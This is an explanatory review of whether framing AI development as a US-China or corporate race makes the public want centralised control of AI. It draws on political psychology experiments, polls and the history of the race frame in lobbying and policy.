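# Does conflict between groups make the public want centralised control of AI?

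## The question and how it is measured

Intergroup conflict is rivalry or violence between groups, such as nations, that people see as "us" and "them". Political psychologists have found that people who see a threat from a rival group tend to want tougher leaders. Politicians and company heads often describe artificial intelligence (AI) development as a race between countries, such as the United States and China, or between firms, such as OpenAI and Google. If the same psychology applies to AI, that description might make the public want centralised control, in which a single leader, national government, state owner or international body makes the decisions about the most capable systems.

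Control of AI here means control by people, and covers who may build the most capable systems, who owns them and who can order a halt. Whether AI systems might escape that control or come to govern people is a separate subject, though fear of either outcome shapes some people's views about who should control AI.

The psychology may not carry over neatly to AI, because people can respond to a race by wanting different policies. Suppose a senator tells an audience that America must beat China to the most powerful AI. One listener might want the government to run the work itself, as it did with the atomic bomb. Another might want the government to leave the companies alone. A third might worry that two nuclear powers are rushing to build something neither understands, and want a treaty.

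Each of those reactions has advocates. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, asked for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning systems at least as good as people at every cognitive task), as MeriTalk reported. A year later, in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), President Donald Trump gave the race as his reason for sparing AI companies "cumbersome regulation". In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) respond to the same rivalry by urging the United States to work on safety, alone and with others, and to avoid provoking a race.

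In this research, threat is the perception that another group could harm the safety, wealth or standing of one's own, so it can rise even when the rival does nothing new. Framing means emphasising some aspects of an issue over others when describing it. For example, two accurate reports on Chinese AI can leave readers thinking about different things if one stresses export earnings and the other stresses missiles. The race frame is a description of AI development as a contest that one side, whether a state or a company, will win.

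Besides conflict, the race frame includes a finishing line, a shortage of time and a penalty for coming second, which ordinary competition lacks. Carmakers, for example, have competed for a century, and nobody expects one of them to win. So when a text about an AI race changes someone's answer, the cause may be hostility to China, a sense of urgency or national pride. Races between companies differ again, because most people belong to neither company and so have no group of their own to side with.

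### Four outcomes

Studies that bear on the question measure four different things:

- The wish for a dominant leader, meaning one whom people see as tough, forceful and ready to intimidate, as opposed to one whom they value for warmth or competence.
- Acceptance of weaker checks on that leader, for instance letting a president ignore the courts or bypass the legislature.
- Support for national government control of AI, which can run from licences for new models to outright state ownership.
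- Support for international control of AI, through a treaty, an inspectorate or a single body with authority over developers everywhere.

A wish for a dominant leader is about the leader's character, so it doesn't show what people want that leader to do about AI. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry, which he regards as critical for global competition, and has encouraged "self-policing". A voter who picks him for his toughness on China therefore gets less government control of AI, though perhaps not less centralised control. Rendall and colleagues cite a New York Times report of September 2026 whose headline has Trump saying that a smart president is all it takes to rein in AI, which would mean few rules but a lot of power for the president.

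Wanting a tough leader is also different from wanting fewer checks on power. Someone who wants a forceful president may still expect him to obey the Supreme Court, and someone who admires quiet administrators may be happy to exempt an emergency AI agency from judicial review. Support for national control can come from distrust of companies, worry about jobs or a bad accident, even without a foreign rival. A rival could raise or lower support for international control, because people may refuse to share authority with an adversary or decide that they need an agreement with it.

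An early survey of Americans gives some evidence that attitudes in this area are not closely linked. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* asked people whether the United States should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, even if that made the arms race worse. It also asked whether the country should work hard to co-operate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. On average people weakly agreed with both statements. The correlation between the two answers was -0.05 on a scale from -1 to 1, so knowing someone's answer to one gave almost no help in guessing the other. Neither statement is about who should control AI, but the result suggests that a researcher who wants to know about one of the four outcomes has to ask about it directly.

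### Polls and experiments

A poll can show how many people hold a view and which views occur together. Suppose Americans who fear China are also more likely to want the government to control AI. This correlation could have several explanations. Fear of China may push people towards government control. People who already like strong government may look for dangers that justify it. Or age may explain both, if older people worry more about China and also trust Washington more. Pollsters can compare people of the same age and party, but they can't adjust for characteristics they didn't record.

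Random assignment makes groups similar even in characteristics nobody recorded. Suppose 1,000 people take part, 400 of whom already favour government control. If researchers toss a coin to place each person in one of two groups, each group will contain about 200 of those 400, and the groups will also roughly match in age, party and everything else. If people chose their own group, 300 of the 400 might end up in the same one. With random assignment, a difference in answers too large to be luck must come from something the researchers did to only one group.

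In a vignette experiment, groups of people read different versions of a short text. Suppose 500 people read that the United States and China are racing to build powerful AI, and another 500 read about the same technology without mention of a rival. Everyone then says whether the federal government should have to approve powerful models before release. If 275 people in the race group agree (55%) and 240 in the other group do (48%), the estimated effect of the race text is 7 percentage points. With groups of this size, chance alone would produce a gap of more than 6 points about one time in twenty, so the result would be evidence of an effect, but not overwhelming evidence.

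A conjoint experiment varies many features at once. For example, 500 people might each make four choices between two proposals for an AI authority. A computer sets each proposal's features at random, such as whether the authority is national or international, whether it answers to the courts, and whether it is cheap or expensive. That makes 2,000 choices among 4,000 proposals. The marginal mean for a feature is the rate at which people choose options with that feature, averaged over all the other features. If 2,000 of the proposals are for a national authority and people choose 1,100 of them, the marginal mean for "national" is 1,100 divided by 2,000, or 0.55. People choose the other 900 times from the 2,000 international proposals, which gives 0.45. In a choice between two options, 0.5 is the neutral point. A respondent who dislikes both proposals still has to pick one, so 0.55 does not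 mean that 55% of the public wants a national AI authority.

Other studies report an odds ratio. If 60 of 100 people in a wartime sample want a forceful leader, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. If 50 of 100 people in a peacetime sample do, the odds are 50 to 50, or 1. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.5. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. In this example, only 1.2 times as many people want such a leader in the wartime sample, so the odds ratio makes the difference sound larger than it is.

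Experiments have their own weaknesses. Respondents answer questions right after reading a one-minute vignette, so a measured effect may fade by the next day. American respondents have also heard about the race with China for years, and those who read the text without a rival probably still have it in mind, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. A text might also raise support for state ownership from 20% to 27%, a clear effect that still leaves most people opposed, so establishing what the public wants takes polls as well as experiments.

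### How the race frame spread, and who used it

*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy news outlet Transformer, dates American fears of losing such a race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2019, when Trump signed an order on national AI strategy, Dai's *Is Trump's AI executive order a Sputnik moment for the US?* compared the competition to a new space race. That December, after the presidential candidate Andrew Yang said in a debate that America was losing "the AI arms race to China", Pascal and Hwang (2019) called the arms-race framing wrong and counterproductive and proposed a mixture of competition and co-operation.

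People have used the idea of an AI race with China to ask for very different things, starting with money. According to a New Yorker report relayed by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later decided that this was a sales pitch. The defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget to counter China, and the Pentagon's request for AI grew from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that the race framing began in the mid-2010s as a defence against regulation and has since also become a case for subsidies, direct investment and export controls.

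The goal of beating China has been used to argue both for and against export controls. In 2021 a national commission on AI led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, urged tighter controls on chip-making equipment, and in October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has called for stricter limits still, arguing that China could otherwise overtake America. Nvidia, which sells the chips, opposes the controls, arguing that America wins when the world uses American technology.

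The most frequent request has been for lighter rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a law article, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to stay ahead. Its first example is Mark Zuckerberg, whose notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included the point that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models, warned on a website run with money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that the bill would let China take the lead. By 2025 Senator Ted Cruz was arguing that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to saddle developers with "European-style regulations". In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024. Most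 of the 21 witnesses came from the industry, and she found that participants portrayed other forms of governance as anything from infeasible to anti-American.

Abiri sees a similar pattern in China, where regulators in 2023 dropped a plan for blanket licensing of generative AI but kept strict rules on content. He grants that the evidence there is more circumstantial, because the government deliberates in private. If he is right, even a highly centralised state can respond to a race by loosening its control over developers.

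In July 2025 the Trump administration made the race frame official policy with *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. The plan opens by saying that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and its introduction compares the contest to the space race. The White House's summary, *America's AI Action Plan*, lists three pillars: faster innovation, more infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The plan calls for less government under the first pillar, where the administration promised to cut "red tape", and more under the third, where it promised to enforce chip export controls more strictly and to lead in evaluating the national-security risks of the most capable models.

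The plan also directed federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding. In *Noteworthy* (2025), CNAS's annotated version of the plan, the think tank's Vivek Chilukuri interpreted this as a way to achieve through funding what Congress had just refused to do by law. The House had passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Trump went further in the December 2025 order that promised companies freedom from cumbersome rules. He directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the commerce secretary to withhold certain broadband funds from states with "onerous" ones. He also asked for a national law to override conflicting state laws, with exceptions including child safety.

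The dispute over how far states can regulate AI developers is unresolved. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the main House bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as outside audits, until a sponsor announced on 19 November 2026 that stronger state laws would still apply.

Federal override of state AI laws complicates measuring public demand for central control. It moves decisions from the states to the federal government, but its supporters want the federal government to regulate very little. A survey question about "putting the federal government in charge of AI" could attract both people who want a strict national regulator and people who want to end California's regulation.

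Few official uses of the frame come close to proposing a state-run AI effort. The best-known example is the commission that asked for a Manhattan Project for AI, but Martina and Tong (2024), in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*, reported that even its members stressed public-private partnerships and gave no specific investment plan. That is well short of nationalising the companies, which is debated separately. Babin (2026), in *Trump sees the China threat*, takes the more common Republican position that the race with China is real and that winning it depends on smart policy, not government control.

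### Whether the race is real

Many people outside the White House believe that the US and China are in an AI race. The Hill found in July 2025 that outside observers generally thought the administration was not overstating the contest or the importance of winning it. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that at a congressional hearing in June 2026, members of both parties supported keeping the American lead. Abiri criticises the race framing but provides some of the best evidence for it. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months, and that in 2018 President Xi Jinping ordered his country to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies.

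Sceptics answer that Beijing has a different goal. Transformer points out that China's main blueprint for AI, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through existing industries. It adds that the government has made no concerted move to pool computing power, which a state-led push for AGI would need. Rendall and colleagues likewise judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) goes further, saying the actual race to AGI is among companies based mostly in the United States. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, an opinion piece from autumn 2026, goes furthest, describing the Chinese threat as a performance by executives and officials who need to justify an unpopular programme.

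The lobbying record is good evidence that industry has promoted the idea of a US-China AI race, but poor evidence that the idea is false, since a company can profit from a true story. The critics are not entirely independent either. Transformer discloses that its main funder, formerly Open Philanthropy, has close links with Anthropic and also funded think tanks that helped to shape Biden's China policy. Much of the disagreement goes away once we specify what the two countries are racing for. Both governments openly compete over chips, standards and military uses of AI, but the case that both are racing to build AGI is much weaker.

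People seldom encounter the race frame on its own. They encounter it in material that also proposes a remedy, such as an advertisement against a state law or a speech for a bigger defence budget. A vignette that copies such material presents the rival and the remedy together, so a shift in the answers could come from either.

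## Theories of why threat might raise demand for central control

Four claims have to be true if a story about an AI race is to end in public support for central control:

- The threat link: the race frame makes people feel more threatened by the rival.
- The leader link: people who feel more threatened want a more dominant leader.
- The institution link: people who want a more dominant leader also accept institutions with fewer checks on power.
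- The AI link: people who accept fewer checks in general also want them for AI, so that one authority decides about the most capable systems.

If threat raises demand for central control through several steps, the final effect can be tiny because some people drop out at each step. Suppose 1,000 people read about the race and 200 of them feel more threatened as a result. If a quarter of the 200 come to want a more dominant leader, half of those 50 accept weaker checks, and half of those 25 want the same for AI, then the text has added about 12 supporters of central control, or 1.2 percentage points. An experiment with 500 people in each group would probably miss an effect that small.

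Threat could also affect people's views on AI policy without making them want a tougher leader. Someone frightened of China may want a federal AI agency and not care how tough the president is. The theories below explain different links between threat and demand for central control, and some leave out a link.

### Evolved followership

When a band of foragers drives off raiders, everyone in the band is safer, including those who did not fight. Each member does best by letting the others fight, but if they all do that, nobody fights. This is the free-rider problem. Laustsen, Sheng and colleagues describe two ways a forceful leader could help in *Cross-cultural evidence that intergroup conflict heightens preferences for dominant leaders*. The leader can punish members who shirk, which keeps the defence together, and can inflict losses on the enemy, which makes another raid less attractive.

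A forceful leader is also dangerous to his own side. Price and Van Vugt (2014), in *The evolution of leader–follower reciprocity*, argue that as leaders gain power relative to their followers, they have less need to offer benefits and more scope to exploit. Followers would therefore do best to back a forceful leader during a conflict and drop him afterwards. According to evolutionary leadership theory, natural selection built this into human psychology as a set of if-then rules. Lonati and Van Vugt (2023), in *Ecology, culture and leadership*, give the examples of following the physically strong in danger and the experienced in unknown territory. Signs of conflict trigger the first rule, and a forceful person then simply looks like a better leader. The conflict hypothesis is the claim that people want more dominant leaders when they perceive conflict between groups.

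The evidence for the evolutionary theory is indirect. Laustsen and colleagues cite the Navajo, who had different leaders in war and peace, but concede that research only partly supports the idea that dominant leaders make their followers better off. The theory could still be right, because a preference that helped foragers could persist among voters it no longer helps. But because it is about choosing a person to follow, it explains why threatened voters might prefer a dominant leader and explains little about whether they also want a licensing agency for AI models.

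A second difficulty is that conflict may not make people want dominance in particular. Jiménez, Flitton and Mesoudi (2021), in *When do people prefer dominant over prestigious political leaders?*, analysed answers from 52,325 people in 54 countries. People who worried more about war were more likely to approve of "a strong leader who does not bother with parliament or elections" and of letting experts, instead of the government, make the decisions. The two associations were equally strong. People who worried more about terrorism were less likely to approve of either. So people who fear war may just want somebody to take charge, and for AI this could be a commission of engineers. The survey question about a strong leader also combines his character with his freedom from parliament, so it can't separate the leader link from the institution link.

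Leaders can also exploit the psychology of threat. Cao, van Prooijen and van Vugt (2026), in *Sharing conspiracy theories and staying in power*, asked 376 Americans to imagine belonging to an Amazonian tribe, at odds with its neighbours, in which several people had died of snake bites. Participants rated a leader who wrongly accused the rival tribe of sending the snakes 5.3 out of 7 for dominance, and one who wrongly called the deaths accidental 4.4. If the result carries over to national politics, a politician who warns about Chinese AI could seem more dominant even if the warning proves false.

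### Authoritarian dispositions

People also differ in how much danger they see to begin with. The psychologist John Duckitt's dual-process model, summarised in *Rediscovering Tomkins' polarity theory*, has two routes to right-wing attitudes. People who see the world as a dangerous place where bad people threaten good ones tend towards right-wing authoritarianism (RWA), which questionnaires measure as support for obedience, convention and harshness towards rule-breakers. Those who see it as a competitive jungle tend towards social dominance orientation (SDO), a preference for hierarchy between groups.

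Framing AI as a race between countries could appeal to people high in either right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) or social dominance orientation (SDO), but lead them to support different AI policies. A reader high in RWA may notice that a hostile regime is gaining on America and want a firm authority to restore order. A reader high in SDO may conclude that some country will dominate and that it should be America. That reader would back a state-funded push to win, but might resent a regulator who slowed the winning company down.

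In *Authoritarianism Beyond Disposition*, Schnelle, Baier and colleagues (2021) review several studies in which people who had scored low on authoritarianism shifted towards it after a threat, while high scorers stayed where they were. They suggest that high scorers feel threatened all the time, whereas low scorers suddenly lose their sense of control. The scale itself may explain part of the pattern, since someone near the top has little room to move up.

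### Compensatory control

Compensatory control theory holds that people need to believe that events are not random. Feeling in control of their own lives gives them that belief. When that feeling weakens, they put more faith in an outside source of order, such as God or the government. Applied to AI, the theory suggests that people who feel unable to influence it will look for someone to be in charge of it. They don't have to want a strong leader, because a stable institution can supply order just as well.

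*God and the government* (Kay, Gaucher and colleagues, 2008) reported experiments in which lowering people's sense of control increased their belief in a controlling God, and one in which it led them to defend their social and political system more strongly. Across 67 nations, lower personal control was also associated with more support for government control.

The best-known of these results did not replicate. Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2018), in *Compensatory control and religious beliefs*, repeated the God experiment with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States, whereas the original had about nine people per group. Participants recalled a recent pleasant event over which they had either total control or none, then rated their belief in a controlling God on a seven-point scale. In the Netherlands, the average rating was 2.55 for those who recalled having no control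 and 2.76 for those who recalled having total control, the reverse of the prediction. In the United States, the averages were 3.37 for no control and 3.20 for total control. If the exercise had no effect, the data were about five times more likely in the Netherlands, and eleven times more likely in the United States, than if it had the predicted effect. Aaron Kay, the lead author of the 2008 paper, was a co-author of the replication.

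The study by Hoogeveen and colleagues left the theory largely untested, because the recall exercise never created the feeling the theory depends on. Participants agreed that they had lacked control over the event they recalled, but they felt no less in control of their lives as a whole. The study also measured only belief in God, so it neither supports nor refutes the result on defending the political system. Other evidence on government is discouraging for the theory, though. In the 54-country data, Jiménez and colleagues found that a felt lack of control did not reliably predict approval of either a strong leader or rule by experts.

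Group-based control theory offers a rival account, in which people who feel powerless recover a sense of control by identifying with a group that can act. That may lead them to reject authorities that look helpless. *Political change as group-based control* (Rodríguez-López, de Lemus and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments run in Spain and France during periods of economic or political crisis. In the first, 146 Spaniards read one of three texts, which said that experts thought the economic crisis was controllable, said that experts thought it wasn't, or was about sport. Support for the traditional conservative party averaged 23 out of 100 among those told the crisis was controllable and 10 among those told it wasn't. The second group also defended the political system less, contrary to what compensatory control theory predicts. Low control reduced support for the main traditional conservative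 party in four of the five studies. However, the first study has the same weakness as the replication, because the text didn't measurably change how much control people felt they had.

If a government seems to be losing on AI, compensatory control theory implies that anxious citizens will keep supporting it, while group-based control theory implies that they will look for someone who promises to get the country to act.

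### The rally effect

In 1970 the political scientist John Mueller used the phrase "rally 'round the flag" for the jumps in a president's approval during international crises. The usual explanation is that an outside danger makes people afraid, makes their nationality matter more to them than their party, and gives them a reason to want decisive action from whoever can take it. Approval of George W. Bush rose from 51% just before the attacks of 11 September 2001 to 86% just after.

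A rally benefits whoever is in office, mild or forceful, so it does not depend on the leader link. It also does not favour any particular AI policy. If the president wants a state-run AI programme, people who rally to him will become more supportive of one. If he wants to leave the companies alone, as Trump mostly does, a rally should make the public less supportive of government control.

Rallies are also less dependable than the Bush case suggests. Seo and Horiuchi (2022), in *Natural Experiments of the Rally 'Round the Flag Effects Using Worldwide Surveys*, used 34,118 survey responses from 27 countries to study 46 militarised disputes between states, and found that the disputes lowered support for national leaders on average. Cassier (2026), in *The myth of rally round the flag*, reported that nearly three months after the United States and Israel began strikes on Iran, most Americans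 disapproved of how Trump had handled the war. *United or Divided?* examines one possible reason, that a deeply polarised society may not unite behind its leader. An AI race is even less likely to trigger a rally, since it has no clear starting date and involves no attack.

### Fear against anger

People can respond to a threat with fear or anger, and none of these theories separates the two. Psychologists who study emotion expect them to have different effects. People get angry when they know whom to blame and feel able to hit back, and anger makes them readier to punish and to take risks. They become afraid when the danger is uncertain and they feel weak, and fear makes them look for safety. Angry people should therefore want someone in charge who will fight, while frightened people should want someone who will protect them, which could mean a general but could equally mean a safety inspector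 or a diplomat.

A text about the AI race can provoke anger ("China stole our chip designs") or fear ("nobody knows what these systems will do"). *Non-political anger shifts political preferences towards stronger leaders* fits the prediction for anger. *Power, anxiety, and conflict*, however, links anxiety about national security to more support for assertive and military policies, which doesn't fit the prediction that fearful people avoid confrontation. Fear of an enemy may affect political preferences differently from fear of a machine.

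### Where the chain may break

The institution link fails if people distrust the authority on offer. Compensatory control theory allows for this. *For God (or) country* (2010) proposes a "hydraulic" relationship, in which faith in one source of order rises as faith in another falls. Kellogg Insight's *Government or God* quotes Kay's explanation that people who see their government as unstable may turn to religion for order. By the same logic, an American who thinks Washington incompetent could feel threatened by China and put her trust in Google. Some people see the government as the danger, and may become more frightened if told that it needs control of AI to beat China.

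Different kinds of threat also go with different political views. Brandt, Turner-Zwinkels and colleagues (2020), in *The Association Between Threat and Politics Depends on the Type of Threat*, tested how six kinds of threat relate to five kinds of political belief among 60,378 people in 56 countries. Of the 30 pairings, six linked threat with more right-wing views, nine linked it with more left-wing views, and 15 showed no reliable link. People who worried about war or terrorism were more right-wing on cultural questions, but they also wanted more government ownership of business and industry, the measure in the study closest to state control of AI. People who worried about government surveillance wanted less government ownership, while worry about losing a job had no reliable link with views on ownership.

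Those are correlations, and they varied by country. Fear of violence was associated with placing oneself further to the right in the United States but further to the left in Kazakhstan. Still, they suggest that an AI threat may not have a single effect on what people want from the state, because one reader of a story about Chinese AI may think of drones, another of her accounting job and a third of facial recognition.

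The rival's form of government also matters. *A Rally for Democracy?* (2025) reports that Russia's invasion of Ukraine led citizens of liberal democracies to rally behind democracy as an ideal and to feel closer to other democratic powers. If Americans see themselves as racing against China's centralised state, the threat could strengthen their attachment to courts and legislatures. They might also want international control of AI, shared with allies but not with China.

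Finally, rivals may share a danger. A race for a prize sets two countries against each other, because what one gains the other loses. But if the main risk is an accident that would hurt both, each has a reason to help the other avoid it. In 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests, though they were still enemies. Similarly, a story about the AI race could leave readers more afraid of AI than of China, and those readers could want a treaty. The race frame would then raise support for international control without raising demand for a tougher president.

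### One headline, four outcomes

The table shows what each theory implies about an American's answers on the four outcomes after she reads in late 2026 that China is about to overtake the United States in AI. These implications are extrapolations, since psychologists developed the theories to explain other things.

| Theory | Dominant leader | Weaker checks on the leader | National government control of AI | International control of AI |
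|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved followership | More support | Somewhat more, while the conflict lasts | No clear prediction | Less, if it means sharing power with the rival |
| Authoritarian disposition, RWA route | More | More | More, if she respects the government | Less |
| Authoritarian disposition, SDO route | More | More, if checks slow America down | More for a push to win, less for safety rules | Much less |
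| Compensatory control | Little change | Little change, since courts are part of the order she defends | More | More, if the body looks strong |
| Group-based control | More, if the leader promises national action | No clear prediction | More for a national effort, less for officials who let China catch up | Less |
| Rally effect | More support for the president, dominant or not | More, if he asks for it | Less, because he favours light rules | Follows his position |
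| Anger | More | More | More for a push to beat China | Less |
| Fear | More, if he seems protective | Unclear | More, especially for safety rules | More if she fears AI, less if she fears China |

A rise in support for a dominant leader would do little to show which theory is right, because most of them allow for one. Support for national control is more informative. If a threatening headline makes a reader want a federal agency to license AI models, and she knows the president opposes one, rallying behind the president cannot be the reason. Compensatory control could be, and a researcher could check by asking whether the headline also made her feel more powerless. If it didn't, fear of the technology would be the better guess.

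## Experiments on imagined war and the wish for dominant leaders

Psychologists can directly test whether feeling threatened makes people want a dominant leader. They ask some volunteers to imagine a war and others to imagine peace, then have everyone choose a leader, often from just a pair of faces. In most of the countries where researchers have looked, volunteers who imagined war preferred more dominant leaders than those who imagined peace, though some of the objections to the method are good.

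### From Bush and Kerry to Crimea

In the 2004 American presidential election, George W. Bush and John Kerry argued over who was fit to lead a country at war. In an early experiment, *The Faces of Leaders*, Little, Roberts and colleagues (2007) tested the two men's features separately from their fame. They blended photographs of ten young men into one anonymous face, then shifted its shape towards Bush's features in one copy and towards Kerry's in another. Most volunteers judged the Bush-like face more masculine and dominant, and the Kerry-like face more likeable, forgiving and intelligent. When 101 other volunteers voted for a face to run the country, 74% chose the Bush-like one for a time of war and 39% for a time of peace. Another 91 people chose between a masculine and a feminine version of one face, and the masculine version won 64% of the votes for war and 40% for peace.

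The voters were 21 years old on average, and each answered the war and peace questions in the same sitting, which made the purpose of the experiment easy to guess. War also changed preferences for traits other than dominance. In later experiments reported in *The perception of attractiveness and trustworthiness in male faces affects hypothetical voting* (Little, Roberts and colleagues, 2012), people valued attractiveness more in a wartime leader and trustworthiness more in a peacetime one.

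In 2017 the political scientists Lasse Laustsen and Michael Bang Petersen tested the idea in a real conflict, Russia's seizure of Crimea. According to *Non-political anger shifts political preferences towards stronger leaders*, they found a stronger preference for dominant leaders only among people who reacted to the conflict mainly with anger.

### The 25-country study

Most of this evidence came from North America and western Europe, but the theory is about how all humans evolved to choose leaders. Laustsen and colleagues therefore surveyed 5,008 people in 25 countries, including the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Kenya and Pakistan, between October 2019 and November 2020. The volunteers first answered questions about themselves and their politics, including short versions of the RWA and SDO scales. A computer then randomly assigned each of them to one of three groups.

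The war group read "Imagine that your country is at war and threatened by enemies" and then said whom they would prefer to lead the country safely through the war. The peace group imagined that all was quiet at home and relations with other countries were friendly, and chose a leader to "make sure that everybody is alright". The control group imagined only that they were about to elect a new leader. Most earlier experiments had left out the control group, so nobody could tell whether imagining war raised the preference for dominant leaders or imagining peace lowered it.

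Each participant then chose between two faces, ten times. Both faces in a pair were versions of the same person, with software shifting the shape of one halfway towards a dominant-looking template and the other halfway towards a mild-looking one. Collaborators in each country picked original faces that could pass for local. In pilot tests, reported in the supplement by Laustsen and colleagues, between 65% and 86% of people identified the intended face as the more dominant, depending on the pair. Guessing would have given 50%, so the alterations were visible but subtle.

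After the faces, participants kept the imagined situation in mind and rated on a seven-point scale how much they would like a leader who was competent, trustworthy, dominant, generous, strong, warm or tough-minded. The researchers combined "dominant", "strong" and "tough-minded" into a single dominance score from 0 to 1.

The war text states outright that readers have enemies and that the war has started, so the experiment skips the step of convincing them that they are under threat. A text about an AI race would first have to persuade readers that a rival's progress endangers them, and would probably affect them less.

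### What imagined war changed

People in the war group chose the dominant face 54% of the time, against 46% in the control group and 42% in the peace group. Imagining war therefore turned a slight preference for the milder face into a slight preference for the dominant one. For AI, the 8-point difference between the war and control groups is a better guide than the 12-point difference between the war and peace groups, because a researcher would compare a text about the AI race with a neutral text, not with one in which all countries are friends.

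Laustsen and colleagues also report an odds ratio of 1.80 for the gap between war and peace, but the percentages give 1.62. The odds of choosing the dominant face are 54 to 46, or 1.17, at 54% and 42 to 58, or 0.72, at 42%. Rounding can't explain the difference, since even 54.5% against 41.5% would give only 1.69.

The explanation is in the statistical model. Some people choose the dominant face most of the time whatever they have just read, and others rarely do. The model gives each person (and each country) a separate starting point, so the 1.80 estimates how much war multiplies the odds for one given person. The 1.62 compares whole groups, and mixing unlike people shrinks the ratio. Two invented people show how this happens:

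| | Chooses dominant face, peace | Chooses dominant face, war | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who usually prefers mild faces | 20% | 31% | 1.8 |
| Person who usually prefers dominant faces | 64% | 76% | 1.8 |
| Average of the two | 42% | 54% | 1.6 |

War multiplies each person's odds by 1.8, from 0.25 to 0.45 for one and from 1.78 to 3.2 for the other. Their average probabilities match the study's 42% and 54%, but the odds ratio between those averages is only 1.6. Both ratios are correct, because the first measures the change for each person and the second the change in the average. As a percentage, 54% is only 1.29 times 42%.

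War made less difference when people described in words the leader they wanted than when they chose faces. The war group's average dominance score was 0.04 higher than that of either other group, or about a quarter of a point on the original seven-point scale. This is about a fifth of the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average, which was 0.19. For faces, the gap between the war and peace groups in the share of dominant faces chosen was 0.12, nearly half the standard deviation of 0.25.

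The two measures, choosing dominant faces and asking for a dominant leader, were also only weakly correlated, at 0.20. Laustsen and colleagues suggest that some people only weakly remembered the instructions by the time they reached the trait questions. This is plausible, and it would also mean that the effect of a single sentence about war can fade within minutes.

### Who took part

The size of the effect varied widely by country. The gap between war and peace was statistically significant in 19 of the 25 countries. In Chile, Denmark, Germany and Singapore it was in the same direction but not statistically significant. Nigeria and Russia showed no gap, which Laustsen and colleagues say they can't explain. The effect was 12 percentage points in the United States and 21 in China, the two countries politicians usually have in mind when they talk about an AI race.

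Those two samples were students, though, with an average age of about 20 in the American sample and 21 in the Chinese one. Most of the other samples were also students or people the researchers could easily reach. Only Denmark and Kenya had samples meant to represent the population. Their gaps were among the smallest in the supplement by Laustsen and colleagues, at 4 points in Denmark and 5 in Kenya, compared with an average of about 13 across the 25 countries.

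The researchers consider their samples less of a problem for the experiment than for comparisons between countries. But random assignment can't ensure that older or less educated people would respond as strongly, and the Danish and Kenyan results give reason to suspect they wouldn't. These are only two countries, however, and the margin of error in Denmark runs from a 3-point gap in the opposite direction to a 10-point gap in the expected one. A cautious reader would expect an effect in the general public, but one smaller than 12 points.

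A further 2,116 people opened the unpaid survey but left before the computer assigned them to a group. Their leaving can't have made the groups differ, but it means the results describe people willing to finish a survey without pay.

Laustsen and colleagues also did not preregister the study, meaning they did not record their planned analysis before they saw the data. Researchers who skip this step can unknowingly choose whichever analysis gives the neatest answer. The main result leaves little room for that because it is a simple comparison of three groups. When the team added back the inattentive volunteers they had excluded, the odds ratio changed only from 1.80 to 1.77.

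### People who already see danger

The conflict hypothesis also implies that people who habitually see the world as threatening should want dominant leaders without any prompting. The RWA and SDO scales provide a test of this. After controlling for age, sex, education, income and the text they had read, the most authoritarian volunteers were 14 percentage points more likely to choose a dominant face than the least authoritarian. For SDO, the difference between the top and bottom of the scale was 9 points. Both scales were also associated with a stated wish for a dominant leader, but RWA was a much stronger predictor. Moving from the bottom to the top of the RWA scale was associated with a rise of 0.31 in the dominance score, compared with 0.08 for SDO. Earlier research in the United States, Poland and Ukraine had mainly pointed to SDO.

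Few people score at the very top or bottom of these scales, so it is more realistic to compare two people one standard deviation (0.17 of the scale) apart on RWA. The more authoritarian person would choose dominant faces about 2 points more often, far less than the effect of the war text. On the verbal measure, her dominance score would be about 0.05 higher, slightly more than the 0.04 increase from the war text.

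Part of the link between RWA and wanting a strong and dominant leader comes from overlap between the questions. One of the eight RWA statements, printed in Laustsen and colleagues' supplement, begins "Our country needs a powerful leader". The link also appears in the results for faces, which are less open to this objection. But RWA was not randomly assigned, so upbringing or religion could influence both RWA and the preference for dominant leaders.

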